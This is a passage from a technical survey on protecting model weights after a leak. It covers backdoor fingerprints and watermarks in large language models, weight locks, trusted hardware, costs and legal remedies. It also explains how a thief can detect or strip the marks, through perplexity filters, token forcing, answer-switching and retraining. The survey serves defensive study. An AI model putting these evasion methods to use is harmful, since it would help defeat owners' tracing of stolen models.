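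Theory offers stronger guarantees, but not for leaked large language models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones by querying them, and as white-box undetectable if no efficient program can do so even with a complete description of the model. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, digital signatures make black-box undetectability possible for any kind of model. The white-box proof covers one construction, for a much simpler kind of model than a large language model, and it assumes that a problem related to Learning with Errors is hard. A thief with leaked weights has white-box access, so an owner cannot rely on the more general black-box result.

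### Triggers that look out of place

The owner can also reveal her mark by testing for it, because a thief who runs a service sees her queries. He can screen them by perplexity, the exponential of the log-perplexity that Nasery and colleagues used in their filter. At a perplexity of 15, each token is, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

*KinGuard* reports a perplexity of 14.6 for its own triggers, which are passages of ordinary narrative. The figure was 86 for Chain&Hash, 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting and 11,249 for ProFlingo, which finds its triggers by automatic search. A filter with a cutoff of 500 would therefore catch typical triggers from the last two schemes but let the others through. The thief can't set the cutoff too low, because the filter would then block real customers who send typing errors, code and fragments of text. The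 thief can recognize some triggers without a perplexity filter. In the version of Instructional Fingerprinting that Nasery and colleagues tested, every trigger contained the words "THIS IS A FINGERPRINT MESSAGE".

Making a trigger more natural creates another problem, because an ordinary customer might send it by accident and get the preset reply. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) therefore calls for triggers that are statistically close to natural text but will not be activated by users by chance.

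A thief can still detect a natural trigger by its effect on the model's answer. *SIF* (2026), which deals with models that take both images and text, considers a thief who runs a small public model alongside the stolen one. The public model doesn't have the mark, so it answers the owner's query differently. The thief can treat the difference as suspicious and return the public model's answer instead. But a small model will often disagree with a much better one on ordinary questions too, so a thief who switches answers too readily loses much of the benefit of the stolen model.

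He can also look for the preset reply without knowing the trigger. In token forcing, he gives the model a single token, lets it continue, and repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. A memorized reply may then appear without the trigger. In *KinGuard*'s tests, this exposed 100% of Instructional Fingerprinting's marks, 50% of Chain&Hash's and none of *KinGuard*'s own. These figures probably overstate what a thief could achieve. According to *DNF* (2026), which reports the same results for the two older schemes, a model counts as exposed if a *known* preset reply appears even once. The thief doesn't know the reply, so he would have to spot it among tens of thousands of continuations. That would be easy if the reply mentioned a fingerprint, but much harder if it were an ordinary word.

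### Traces of a key in the weights

Without the key, the tiered models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* do not give bad answers that would reveal the lock, so a thief might never suspect that they contain more than the public version. But training on the private data leaves a trace, because the neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others.

The researchers built a simple detector that ranks units by the size of their weights and picks the smallest. They measured its success by an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of picked units that really are keyed) with recall $R$ (the share of keyed units that it picks):

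$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. On the model with the hidden biographies, it was 54.2%. The researchers gave the detector the number of keyed units, and it picked exactly that many, which makes precision and recall equal. With 1,000 keyed units, it would have picked 1,000 and identified 542 correctly. That is much better than chance, because only about 5% of the model's weights are keyed. A real thief would have to estimate the number of keyed units and would probably do worse. On a model with three keys, the best score was 41.3%.

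The detector did not recover the key, which also specifies the pairs of units to swap. Even with a perfect list of $2k$ keyed units, a thief would face

$$(2k-1)\times(2k-3)\times\cdots\times 3\times 1$$

possible pairings, or about $3 \times 10^{78}$ for just 100 units. That number is reassuring only if he cannot find the pairs one at a time, which the tests with partial keys suggest but do not prove. The researchers suggest hiding the trace by training the keyed units to have weights of ordinary size.

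### Why a watermark is harder to attack blindly

A thief can usually tell when he has broken a lock, but he has trouble knowing whether he has removed a watermark. The argument for this asymmetry has several steps:

1. A locked model performs badly without its key, and the thief can measure how badly on examples whose correct answers he knows.
2. He can therefore score every attempt to unlock it, keep the changes that help and stop when the model is good enough.
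3. A watermarked model performs well whether or not the mark is still there, so its accuracy tells him nothing about the mark.
4. What matters is the score $m(M, s)$ on the owner's test, and he cannot calculate it without her secret $s$.
5. He therefore doesn't know which changes weaken the mark or when it is safe to stop.

A mistake can also be more serious for a thief when he is removing a watermark than when he is unlocking a model. A failed attempt to unlock a model uses some computing time, and the thief can try again in private. If he wrongly believes he has removed a watermark, he may find out only after he has released the model and the owner has tested it. To be safe, he has to change the model more than necessary, which may damage it.

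The claim that the thief cannot measure the mark is weaker when the method is public, as Nasery and colleagues assume. He can insert his own marks by the same method, attack them, and use his own secrets to test whether they survive. If all of 20 practice marks disappear, he can be 95% confident that the attack removes at least 86% of such marks. That figure applies to the owner's mark only if it behaves like his, which it may not if he has guessed the method incorrectly or if recently added marks are easier to remove. *Construction-Driven Injection* assumes a thief who doesn't know what form the mark takes, and he would gain little from this practice. But an owner may have to explain her method the first time she uses it to accuse someone, so it is safer to assume that later thieves will know it.

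Some marks also show up in ordinary use. The statistical mark that Nasery and colleagues studied leaked into unrelated texts, so a thief could watch the traces fade as he suppressed it. But their attacks hid this mark least completely, so a thief who can see a mark can't necessarily remove it.

A trained detector gives the thief less certain feedback. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a mark has survived his attack, and the detector then reports no mark. The chance falls to 5% if the detector is right 95% of the time, but only to 40% if it is right 60% of the time. The detector was also trained on intact marks, so it might miss a damaged mark that would still pass the owner's test.

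The thief can avoid needing feedback by training a new network on the stolen network's outputs for public data. Shafieinejad and colleagues removed trigger marks this way without knowing the triggers. The method takes about as much computing as training a network normally, so the thief mainly saves the work of labeling data. Few thieves could afford to do this for a large language model.

How easily a thief can detect a lock depends on how much it lowers performance. Xue and colleagues describe a scheme by Luo and others that adds different amounts of noise to a model's outputs depending on the user's level of access. Suppose a lock of this kind reduces accuracy from 95% to 88%. A thief could usually detect the drop with about 100 labeled examples, but only if he knows that the model should score 95%. If he doesn't notice, he still has a model that is 88% accurate, which may be well above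 his retraining baseline. So when a lock lowers performance on all inputs, the owner can hide it only by keeping the drop small, which leaves the thief with much of the model's accuracy.

That trade-off is less severe when a lock removes one ability and leaves the rest of the model intact. A thief with a tiered model may be satisfied with the public version, and the trace in the weights may be the only sign that the model can do more. Restrictions on data can also be mistaken for ordinary failures, because models often fail on unfamiliar data. A firm that tried the restricted house-number network on envelopes would see it misread about six digits in seven and might conclude that the network was unsuited to the job.

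## What each kind of protection costs and who pays

Ownership verification costs an owner little until her model leaks. She can mark a large language model in minutes, but after a leak she has to search for copies, test them, hire experts and perhaps spend years in court. Active protection takes extra training or computing from the start, so it costs money even if nobody steals the model. It also affects honest users, who may get slower or less accurate answers and have to look after keys.

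| | Ownership verification | Active protection |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Owner: inserting the mark | Owner: locking the model, sometimes by training it from scratch |
| In ordinary use | Almost nothing | Owner and honest users: slower or worse answers, keys, updates, lock-outs |
| After a leak | Owner: searching, testing, experts, litigation. Innocent developers: answering false accusations | Owner: new keys for the copies she still controls |

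### Inserting a mark

Xiong and colleagues inserted their iSeal mark into a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights in five minutes on one A100, a common data-center chip. Instructional Fingerprinting also took five minutes, and WLM, an older method, took 233. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, even WLM costs less than $8. *SEAL* (2025) describes a 64-bit mark in the weights that takes about five minutes to insert and check. It needs 1.6 gigabytes of the chip's memory, while the white-box Gradient test needs 72.

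Marks usually reduce accuracy only slightly. The early marks by Uchida and Adi did not reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. For language models, the loss seems to depend on how many triggers the owner inserts. *ForgetMark* (2026) compares schemes on 18 tasks, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Its own mark, with 100 secret prompts, shifted accuracy slightly more than two older schemes did with 8 and 10 prompts. With 25 prompts, its average accuracy was essentially unchanged. An owner who wants many triggers, so that some still work when a thief's service suppresses others, may therefore have to accept a small loss of accuracy. Choosing the preset replies carefully can reduce this loss, according to *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*.

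Giving each of 1,000 customers a different mark would take about 83 hours of computing at five minutes per mark, which is still not much. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) removes most of this work by training a separate network that turns a written description of a new mark directly into the necessary weight changes. Two of the models marked this way, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, became slightly worse on average.

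### Finding and testing suspects

The amount of computation a black-box test needs depends mainly on how many queries it uses. The multiple-choice test by Wu and colleagues needs only 20. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the owner's model answers wrongly in an unusual way. The tester asks each question with its four options in four different orders, which makes 160 queries. Preparing the questions took about 4.5 minutes and checking a suspect took 38 seconds. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated model pairs, the test caught 87.8% of related ones.

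LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), takes far more work. It uses 300 optimized prompts, each of which takes about 0.2 hours to prepare on one GPU, or 60 hours in all. In the black-box version, the tester sends each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries over about 28 minutes. The extra work did not make LLMPrint accurate in the *Stemma* benchmark, where its AUC was 0.516, barely better than guessing. *Stemma* presents both the benchmark and its own test, so the benchmark may favor that test. A service could also notice 30,000 repetitive queries much more easily than 160 ordinary-looking questions.

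Investigating false alarms soon takes longer than running the queries. At 38 seconds each, testing 10,000 unrelated public models would take about 106 hours of computing, plus the time to download them. A 1% false positive rate would produce roughly 100 false alarms, and if an analyst needed two days for each, investigating them all would take about 200 working days.

A false alarm that leads to an accusation also harms the accused developer, who may have to hire lawyers and disclose private training records. Zhang and colleagues warn of legal and reputational harm from false accusations and advise against using their test as the sole basis for enforcement.

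### Going to court

In the United States, an owner might sue for theft of a trade secret. According to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten*, federal trade secret cases that reached summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 796 days to do so. The 157 cases that went to trial took a median of 1,124 days, or just over three years. About 65% of cases probably ended in a settlement, 15% in a win for the claimant and 4% in a win for the defendant. Most of the rest ended on procedural grounds.

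These figures cover all kinds of trade secrets, so they are only a rough guide to disputes over model weights. Three years is a long time for a language model, and Mistral's chief executive was already calling Miqu an old model when it leaked. A judgment might still bring in money. Lex Machina (2026), a legal data company, counted more than $716 million in actual damages and $510 million in punitive damages from juries in the same three years. But the owner can collect only if she can identify the defendant and the defendant can pay, and an anonymous uploader may not meet either condition.

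An owner can avoid most of these later costs by deciding not to pursue a copy, as Mistral apparently did with Miqu. But an owner who trains a lock spends that money whether or not the model leaks.

### Training a model with a lock

The tiered models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* give the clearest measurement of what a lock adds to training. In the simplest version, every training step runs the model twice, once in the public arrangement and once in the keyed one, which roughly doubles the computation. The researchers found that they could run the keyed arrangement only once every $f$ steps, so that the extra computation falls to about

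$$\frac{100}{f}\ \text{percent}.$$

With $f = 20$, that is 5%, and the keyed version came close to the quality it reached with training at every step. Training it even less often saved little and made it worse.

The public version also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error on public text. If both increases apply, training takes $1.05 \times 1.06 \approx 1.11$ times as much computation, or about $1.1 million extra on a $10 million training run. An owner who skips the additional steps saves about half of that, but everyone who uses the public version gets a slightly worse model. The researchers measured both increases on a model with 180 million weights, and the figures may not hold for one a thousand times larger.

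This lock also has to be there from the start, so an owner with a finished model would have to pay for the entire training run again. AdaLoc, the lock by Wang and colleagues that removes the largest 5% of the weights, works on finished models without retraining. However, when the owner later updates the model, she may change only the key weights. On CIFAR-10, authorized users got 91.3% accuracy after such an update, compared with 94.3% after an unrestricted one. For a language model that classifies tweets, the figures were 66.2% and 74.5%. On CIFAR-100 the restricted update did slightly better than the unrestricted one, so the owner has to measure the effect for each task.

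Other kinds of active protection vary just as much in how far they reduce accuracy for honest users. The best image-scrambling lock reduced it by about one point on ImageNet, the original data restriction by about seven in NTLBench, and a wake word by 14 on one Mistral model.

### Running the model in trusted hardware

The main drawback of an enclave is that it slows the model down, since it doesn't change the model's answers. The model can run up to 50 times slower on an ordinary processor. The slowdown is far smaller in the enclaves built into recent Nvidia GPUs, although measurements of it vary.

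*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the B200 chip on a single machine, changing only whether the protection was on. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the older H100. All the rows below except the one on training show how fast a language model answers.

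| Chip and workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| B200, four chips, well configured | about 1.5% |
| B200, eight chips, well configured | about 3% |
| B200, one chip, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| B200, eight chips, training | 10–13% |
| H100, tests by Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% |
| H100, one chip, Mistral model with 7 billion weights | 15.0% |
| H100, one chip, Qwen model with 30 billion weights | 17.5% |

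The large difference between the B200 rows comes mainly from how the software submits work to the chip. Calculating one token can take hundreds of small jobs, and with the protection on, the processor sends each job through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time to submit a job from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simplified model with about 181 jobs per step, the protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the software submitted the jobs separately, but only 4% longer when they were recorded in advance and submitted as a single bundle.

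Even with bundling, encrypting the traffic between chips takes time, so eight chips lost more speed than four. Training slowed the most because the chips exchange a great deal of data. The arithmetic inside each chip ran at almost full speed.

For the two H100 rows at the bottom, the paper gives throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed. These percentages show how many more servers an operator would need for the same output. Users also waited 21% to 27% longer for a complete answer. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity at first, then measuring the actual workload. Their results may partly reflect software that wasn't tuned for the enclave, but many customers will run such software.

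Whoever runs the servers pays for the extra capacity, whether that is the model's owner or a customer hosting the model on its own premises. The customer also benefits, because the enclave hides its prompts from the company that operates the data center. A bank with confidential documents might want that protection even if the model were public.

### Decrypting the weights for every query

Deep-Lock, which decrypts every weight each time someone uses the model, would be harder to run at this scale. Alam and colleagues found no significant delay for their two smaller image classifiers, but the delay was greater for the largest, which has only 1.25 million weights. They ran the calculations one after another in software and expect parallel hardware to be much faster.

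Asad and Grunseid put the top speed of one processor core at about 13.9 gigabytes per second for standard AES encryption. At that speed, decrypting the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights would take about 10 seconds before the model could begin to answer. Using many cores could shorten the wait, but they would have to repeat the work for every query. Keeping the decrypted weights in memory would avoid this, but it would remove the protection that Deep-Lock is meant to add.

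### Keys, updates and lock-outs

Smaller keys are easier for an owner to distribute. The researchers estimate that the key for a tiered model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes. An AdaLoc key for a model of that size would contain 5 billion weights, or 10 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Updates can take more work and data transfer than the first delivery. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of organizations piloting AI models in 2024 relied on frequent updates, often weekly or monthly. With the older weight locks, an update tends to undo the lock, so the owner has to lock the model again and send every customer a new copy. For 100 customers and a 140-gigabyte model, that is 14 terabytes per update. With AdaLoc, the owner would send only the new keys, about 0.7 terabytes in total.

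Locks can also shut out people who have paid. A customer may lose the key, replace the chip that holds it, or fail an attestation check after a routine software change. If a model needs a key from the owner's server for every session and the server is down 0.1% of the time, customers lose access for almost nine hours a year. A watermark cannot lock customers out. Research papers on locks usually report accuracy and speed, so owners have to estimate the cost of lock-outs and staff time themselves.

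### An invented example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will leak and that a leak would cost its owner $10 million. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected loss without any protection is $500,000. If a measure costs $C$ and averts or recovers a share $e$ of the loss, its expected net benefit is

$$p\,L\,e - C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a leak and $L$ is the loss.

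A lock costs $200,000 and prevents 60% of the loss. It saves an expected $300,000, for a net benefit of $100,000. A watermark costs $20,000, gives the owner a 30% chance of finding the copy, and lets her recover half the loss if she finds it. It saves an expected $0.05 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = \$75{,}000$, for a net benefit of $55,000. The lock has the greater net benefit, but the watermark saves more per dollar spent.

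Now suppose thieves can repair most of the damage by retraining the locked model, so the lock averts only 20% of the loss. It saves $100,000 but costs $200,000, which leaves the owner $100,000 worse off than with no lock. At these prices, a lock has to avert at least 40% of the loss to pay for itself.

The example leaves out costs that can change the answer. If the owner spends $1 million on lawyers whenever she finds a copy, the expected legal cost is $0.05 \times 0.3 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$15{,}000$, and the watermark's net benefit falls to $40,000. If 20 customers each spend $5,000 managing keys, they pay $100,000 in total, as much as the owner gains from the lock. She may overlook that cost unless they demand a lower price.

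An owner can measure the extra computing and lost accuracy on her own model quite precisely. The chance of a leak is much harder to estimate, because leaks are rare and companies may not report them. In the original example, the watermark has the greater net benefit if the chance of a leak is below 4%, and the lock does if it is above 4%. The chance of finding a copy is also uncertain, because nobody can count the copies that owners never find.

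The share of the loss that a lock averts is probably the hardest number to estimate. The owner can test the lock only against attacks she thinks of, while a thief can keep the file and try methods that researchers publish years later. The share also depends on the thief's retraining baseline.

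## Which thieves and harms each protection stops, and how the two combine

A watermark works best against a thief who sells the model openly, while a lock works best against one who cannot repair the locked model. Many thieves fit neither description, so an owner has to consider who is likely to take the model and what they would do with it.

| Who has the copy | Ownership verification | Active protection |
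|---|---|---|
| A rival selling access | Strong, if the mark survives and a court or host will act | Weak, if he can afford to remove the lock |
| A firm using it privately offline | None, unless an insider reports the firm | Useful, if the firm lacks data for retraining |
| A person who wants it for harm | Almost none | Useful, if it keeps him below the ability he needs |
| A licensed customer who passes on model and key | Can identify the customer, if each copy has its own mark | None, if he can copy the key |
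| A thief who adapts it to another task | Good with access to the weights, poor with triggers | Partial, if the lock makes the copy a worse starting point |
| A well-funded thief | Some, if he sells openly where courts will help | Little |

### Six cases

A rival who sells access to the model has to let customers query it, so the owner can usually query it too. If it gives the preset answers to her triggers, she has grounds to complain to the company hosting the service or to sue. But the rival can suppress those answers, and he has little to fear if he works in a country where she cannot sue. A lock hurts him only if he can't remove it, and he has more reason than most thieves to pay for its removal because he can spread the cost over all his customers.

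Suppose an insurance company runs the copy on an internal server to sort claims. The owner can't run her test unless an employee talks or a contract lets her inspect the company's systems. A lock gives the company bad answers from the first day, but the company can remove it by retraining the model on years of past claims and the decisions its staff made. It could also fine-tune an open model on those records, so it might gain little from the leak anyway. A lock is more effective against a firm without such records.

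The threat of a lawsuit means little to someone who wants the model for an attack and ignores the law. Proof that he used the owner's model would come after the harm, and it would not identify him. Only active protection can get in his way. Let $h$ be the performance he needs. As before, $F$ is the unlocked model's performance, $B$ the retraining baseline and $T$ the best he gets out of the locked weights. The leak makes the harm possible only if

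$$B < h \le F,$$

and the lock then prevents it only if $T < h$. Suppose $B$ is 40, $h$ is 60 and $F$ is 80. A lock that holds him to 65 removes 15 of the 40 points he would have gained, but he can still carry out the attack. A lock that holds him to 55 stops him. Even then, it protects only until somebody else posts an unlocked copy.

A lock fails if a licensed customer can copy its key and pass it on with the model. If each customer's copy carries its own mark, the owner can tell whose copy leaked and sue that customer for breach of contract, but the leaked files keep working. A key inside a chip or an enclave is harder to pass on, and a restriction on data still applies after the key becomes public.

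Adapting a model to another task can destroy a trigger mark by accident. For example, a thief might replace the last layer of a stolen image classifier and train it to sort photographs of moles into benign and malignant. A trigger meant to produce the label "automobile" would then fail, because the new model has no such label. A test that examines the weights may still work, since most of the layers come from the owner's model, but the owner would first need a reason to suspect a skin-cancer model. Some locks, such as image scrambling, make the stolen copy a worse starting point for a new task.

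A thief with plenty of data and computing power could train an equally good model himself, so the leak mainly saves him money and time. If training would cost him $100 million and removing the lock costs $2 million, the lock reduces his savings by only 2%. He can also afford the most thorough attacks on a watermark. If he works for a government that uses the model only internally, the owner can't test his copy, and probably no court would help her.

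### Who acts on a positive test

A positive ownership test protects the owner only if someone with power over the copy or the thief acts on it, such as a platform that deletes the files or a court that orders the thief to pay. Whether they will act depends largely on the owner's legal rights.

Copyright would be the most useful right because it applies to strangers as well as customers. However, according to the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, written by the law firm Sidley Austin, no American decision had squarely established copyright in model weights by the middle of 2026, and such protection is unlikely. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) sets out the argument against it. US copyright requires a human author with creative control over the work. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but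 an automatic process then sets billions of numbers. Even if a court accepted the developer as the author, it might deny protection because the weights are functional.

This argument is weakest on how much control is enough. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that developers have some control, for instance when they train a model to take a particular political viewpoint. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes someone the author of the weights. The French law firm Dreyfus, in *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), concludes that neither copyright nor the European database right protects a trained model as such, and recommends relying mainly on trade-secret law.

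In the United States, too, trade secrets and contracts are the main protections. To count as a trade secret, information must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Chambers lists encryption, tiered access and monitoring among the usual measures. An owner can use this law against an employee who copied the weights in breach of a duty of confidence. The owner has a weaker case against people who download a file that has been public for months, because they can argue that it is no longer secret.

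A lawsuit can also give the owner better evidence. American courts can order a defendant to hand over model weights if they are relevant to the case. An owner who has only a black-box match might therefore get the weights and run one of the far more reliable white-box tests.

Contracts have a narrower reach because they bind only the people who agreed to them, as Henderson and Lemley explain. Mistral could have sued its customer over miqu, but people who downloaded the files from Hugging Face had no contract with Mistral.

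Platforms can act faster than courts. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law, a site can avoid paying damages over its users' uploads if, among other conditions, it removes material after a valid notice. When the weights of Meta's Llama model spread in 2023, Meta sent such notices. Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up, as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices. Anthropic had more success in 2026 after it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Freire reports in *AI code leak exposes the fault lines of copyright* that Anthropic's notices removed more than 8,000 copies from GitHub. However, copyright covers code that people write, and it may not cover model weights, so an owner of leaked weights may have no valid basis for such a notice.

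The same uncertainty affects locks. The DMCA also prohibits breaking access controls on copyrighted works. If weights are not copyrighted, a thief who removes a lock from them has probably not violated that rule.

In China, the company behind the video app Douyin won a case over copied model weights. It had trained a model that turns selfies into animated characters, and a competitor, Yiruike, launched a similar effect in its B612 app. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that this court upheld a judgment for Douyin on March 31, 2025, under China's law against unfair competition, but not under copyright law. The court compared the two models and found their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers nearly identical, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. The reported proof was this comparison, with no mention of a watermark.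 In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court included a dispute over model weights in its list of typical cases, which it publishes to make rulings more consistent, according to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

An American owner might not win the same way. Henderson and Lemley expect federal copyright law to block most state unfair competition claims based on copying, even when copyright does not protect the copied material.

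### ActiveGuard

Some schemes combine a lock with customer identities and an ownership mark. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ActiveGuard*, built one for image classifiers:

1. The owner gives each customer a class and a low confidence, such as "airplane" at 30%. She alters an image until the network gives that answer, and the altered image becomes the customer's fingerprint. Ordinary images rarely produce such low confidence.
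2. She adds a control layer after the end of the network. If a user submits an image whose top confidence is within one percentage point of 20%, 30% or 40%, the program reloads the network without this layer.
3. For everyone else, the control layer returns a random class.
4. She also trains a 13-digit watermark into the weights of one layer, so that she can prove ownership.

The CIFAR-10 network was 91.46% accurate for authorized users and 10% accurate for others. The figures for handwritten digits were 99.15% and 8.92%. The researchers created identities for 30 customers, and between 96% and 100% of each customer's fingerprints passed the check. In each test, between 0.01% and 0.1% of 10,000 forged fingerprints passed.

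Those forgery rates are low for an online service that blocks users after a few failures. But a thief with the files needs only one success, which he can expect after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tries on his own computer. He doesn't even need a fingerprint, because he can delete the control layer. The network underneath is complete and works normally, so the lock removes none of the value of a leak. Xue and colleagues assumed that forgers knew nothing about the mechanism, and they did not test deleting the layer.

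Of the two protections, the watermark is the one that could help after a leak. In the CIFAR-10 network, all 13 digits of the watermark survived 50 passes of fine-tuning on 7,000 images. They also survived when the researchers set 90% of the weights to zero, which reduced accuracy to 48%. The smaller network lost its watermark when they set half the weights to zero, although it still classified 98.9% of digit images correctly. Leaving the digits 0, 1 and 2, which correspond to small weights, out of the watermark solved that problem.

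### Sharing one set of signals

*ActiveGuard* keeps the customers' fingerprints separate from the owner's watermark. The earlier *Active DNN IP protection* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses one set of secret signals for both. According to Xue and colleagues' 2020 survey, each customer gets a few images containing a small number of the signals, which activate a backdoor with medium probability. The owner has all the signals and can activate it with high probability, which distinguishes the owner from customers.

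The scheme recognized up to 100% of authorized users and none of the forged fingerprints. Accuracy fell by 0.52 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.61 on CIFAR-100, and rose by 0.65 on Fashion-MNIST. The owner's test worked every time after pruning, which sets small weights to zero, and between 83% and 93% of the time after fine-tuning. But since ordinary accuracy barely changed, the weights seem to work for anyone who has them. The program around the model would then have to block unauthorized users, and a thief can run the weights without that program.

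Customers could also pool their signals. If there are 12 signals and each customer has three, four customers with no signals in common would together have all 12 and could pass the owner's test. The owner could limit this by keeping some signals to herself.

### ActiveDaemon

*ActiveDaemon* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds the lock into the network itself. A separate encoder network turns a customer's eight-character name into a faint noise pattern, called a token, and blends it into an image. The token is different for every image. The owner trains the classifier to answer correctly when an image carries a token and wrongly when it doesn't. A decoder can read the name back from the image, so a hosted service can check each query against a list of customers. Letters and digits alone allow $36^8$ possible names, about 2.8 trillion.

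On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.4% with a token and 11.3% without one, compared with 93.4% for an unprotected network. On 400 classes from ImageNet, accuracy was 75.4% with a token and under 2% without one. The decoder correctly read between 98.5% and 99.9% of the bits in the names. Neither random noise nor a token made for a different image unlocked the network.

The lock was weaker against a thief who had the training data and searched for a pattern that restores accuracy. Such a thief reached up to 47.66% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning appeared to fail, but in these tests Ren and colleagues always retrained the model for a different task. After 50 passes, a locked CIFAR-10 network reached only 26.4% on CIFAR-100 without tokens, while a network trained on CIFAR-100 from the start reached 73.8%. They conclude that a thief would do better to train a new model, but the large gap suggests that the attack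 was badly tuned, since retraining all the weights should come much closer to a new network's accuracy. These tests also left out the more obvious attack, which is to fine-tune the network on its original task using ordinary images with correct labels.

A dishonest customer could also defeat the lock directly, because authorized users may receive the encoder. The owner trains the classifier on tokens made from random names, so anyone with the encoder and a leaked copy can probably type any eight characters and get correct answers. Removing a customer from the service's list does not affect that copy. Ren and colleagues leave theft by employees and legitimate users to future work.

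### Identities that do not trace a leak

ActiveDaemon and ActiveGuard put user identities in the inputs and give every customer the same network, so weights that appear online don't show who leaked them. The identities therefore don't provide traceability, which *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) defines as being able to identify the dishonest user from the suspicious model.

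*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer. Each user gets a secret signing key and a copy of the model with its own set of trigger labels, so the owner can trace a copy by finding which set it matches. The system also checks a digital signature with every query and ruins the answers if the signature is invalid. Outsiders cannot forge a signature, but the network makes the correct prediction before the system ruins it, so a thief with white-box access can try to bypass the check.

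### Does the watermark survive unlocking?

A watermark in the weights survives if the thief unlocks the model by finding the key or deleting an added layer, since neither changes the marked weights. Retraining is a greater threat to the watermark. ActiveGuard's fine-tuning results are encouraging, but those tests started with a network that already worked. Removing a lock from the weights means teaching the network to give different answers to ordinary inputs, which may change the weights much more than fine-tuning a working network does. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most trigger schemes offer little theoretical guarantee of the robustness they claim. An owner who wants both protections should therefore have someone break the lock and then check whether the watermark is still readable.

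It is safer to insert the mark before locking the model, because inserting it by fine-tuning a locked model could weaken the lock, as ordinary updates did to the older weight locks. If the lock changes only some of the weights, the owner can put the mark in the others, where it is less likely to disappear when a thief repairs the locked weights.

A lock can also hide a trigger mark from the owner's test, because a model that gives wrong answers without the key may also give the wrong answer to a trigger. A thief's service might have removed the lock or might add the key automatically, so the owner should send each trigger both with and without the key. This gives an innocent model two chances to match, which would raise the false positive rate of the earlier 20-trigger test from about 7 in a million to at most 14 in a million.

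### One secret or two?

Using one secret for both purposes is convenient but rarely necessary. Even with non-transferable learning, which can serve both, the owner can choose a different patch for each. Sharing the secret creates several problems:

- Customers need the key to use the model, so knowing it does not show who made the model.
- An owner who reveals the key in court may open every locked copy.
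- A thief who removes the lock may remove the evidence with it.
- Restored accuracy would then also tell him that the evidence is probably gone.

Separate secrets avoid these problems, and inserting a mark takes only minutes. The owner can give customers the key without revealing the ownership secret.

### When a second protection is worth adding

Using a lock and a watermark together makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. A lock can stop a private user whom the owner would never find. If a skilled thief breaks the lock and posts the result, the posted copy may still carry the watermark, which would let the owner identify it in any public service that uses it.

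Combining a lock with a mark helps less if the same thieves can defeat both. Suppose 30% of thieves can break the lock and 30% can remove the mark. If the two abilities were unrelated, only 9% of thieves could do both. If the same thieves had both abilities, the figure would be 30%, and the second protection would do nothing against them. The truth is probably closer to 30%, because data, computing power and knowledge of the method help with both tasks.

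A weak lock can be worse than none because it burdens honest customers, while a thief with the files can remove it by deleting one layer or retraining for an hour. The owner may also become less careful about who can copy the weights because she thinks the lock will protect them. *Turn Passive to Active* lists resistance to an attacker who knows the mechanism as one of its criteria for active protection. A lock that fails this test still keeps out people who won't look for a way around it, and it might help show a court that the owner took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret. But encrypting the stored file and limiting who can read it would serve that legal purpose too, without making the model less accurate.
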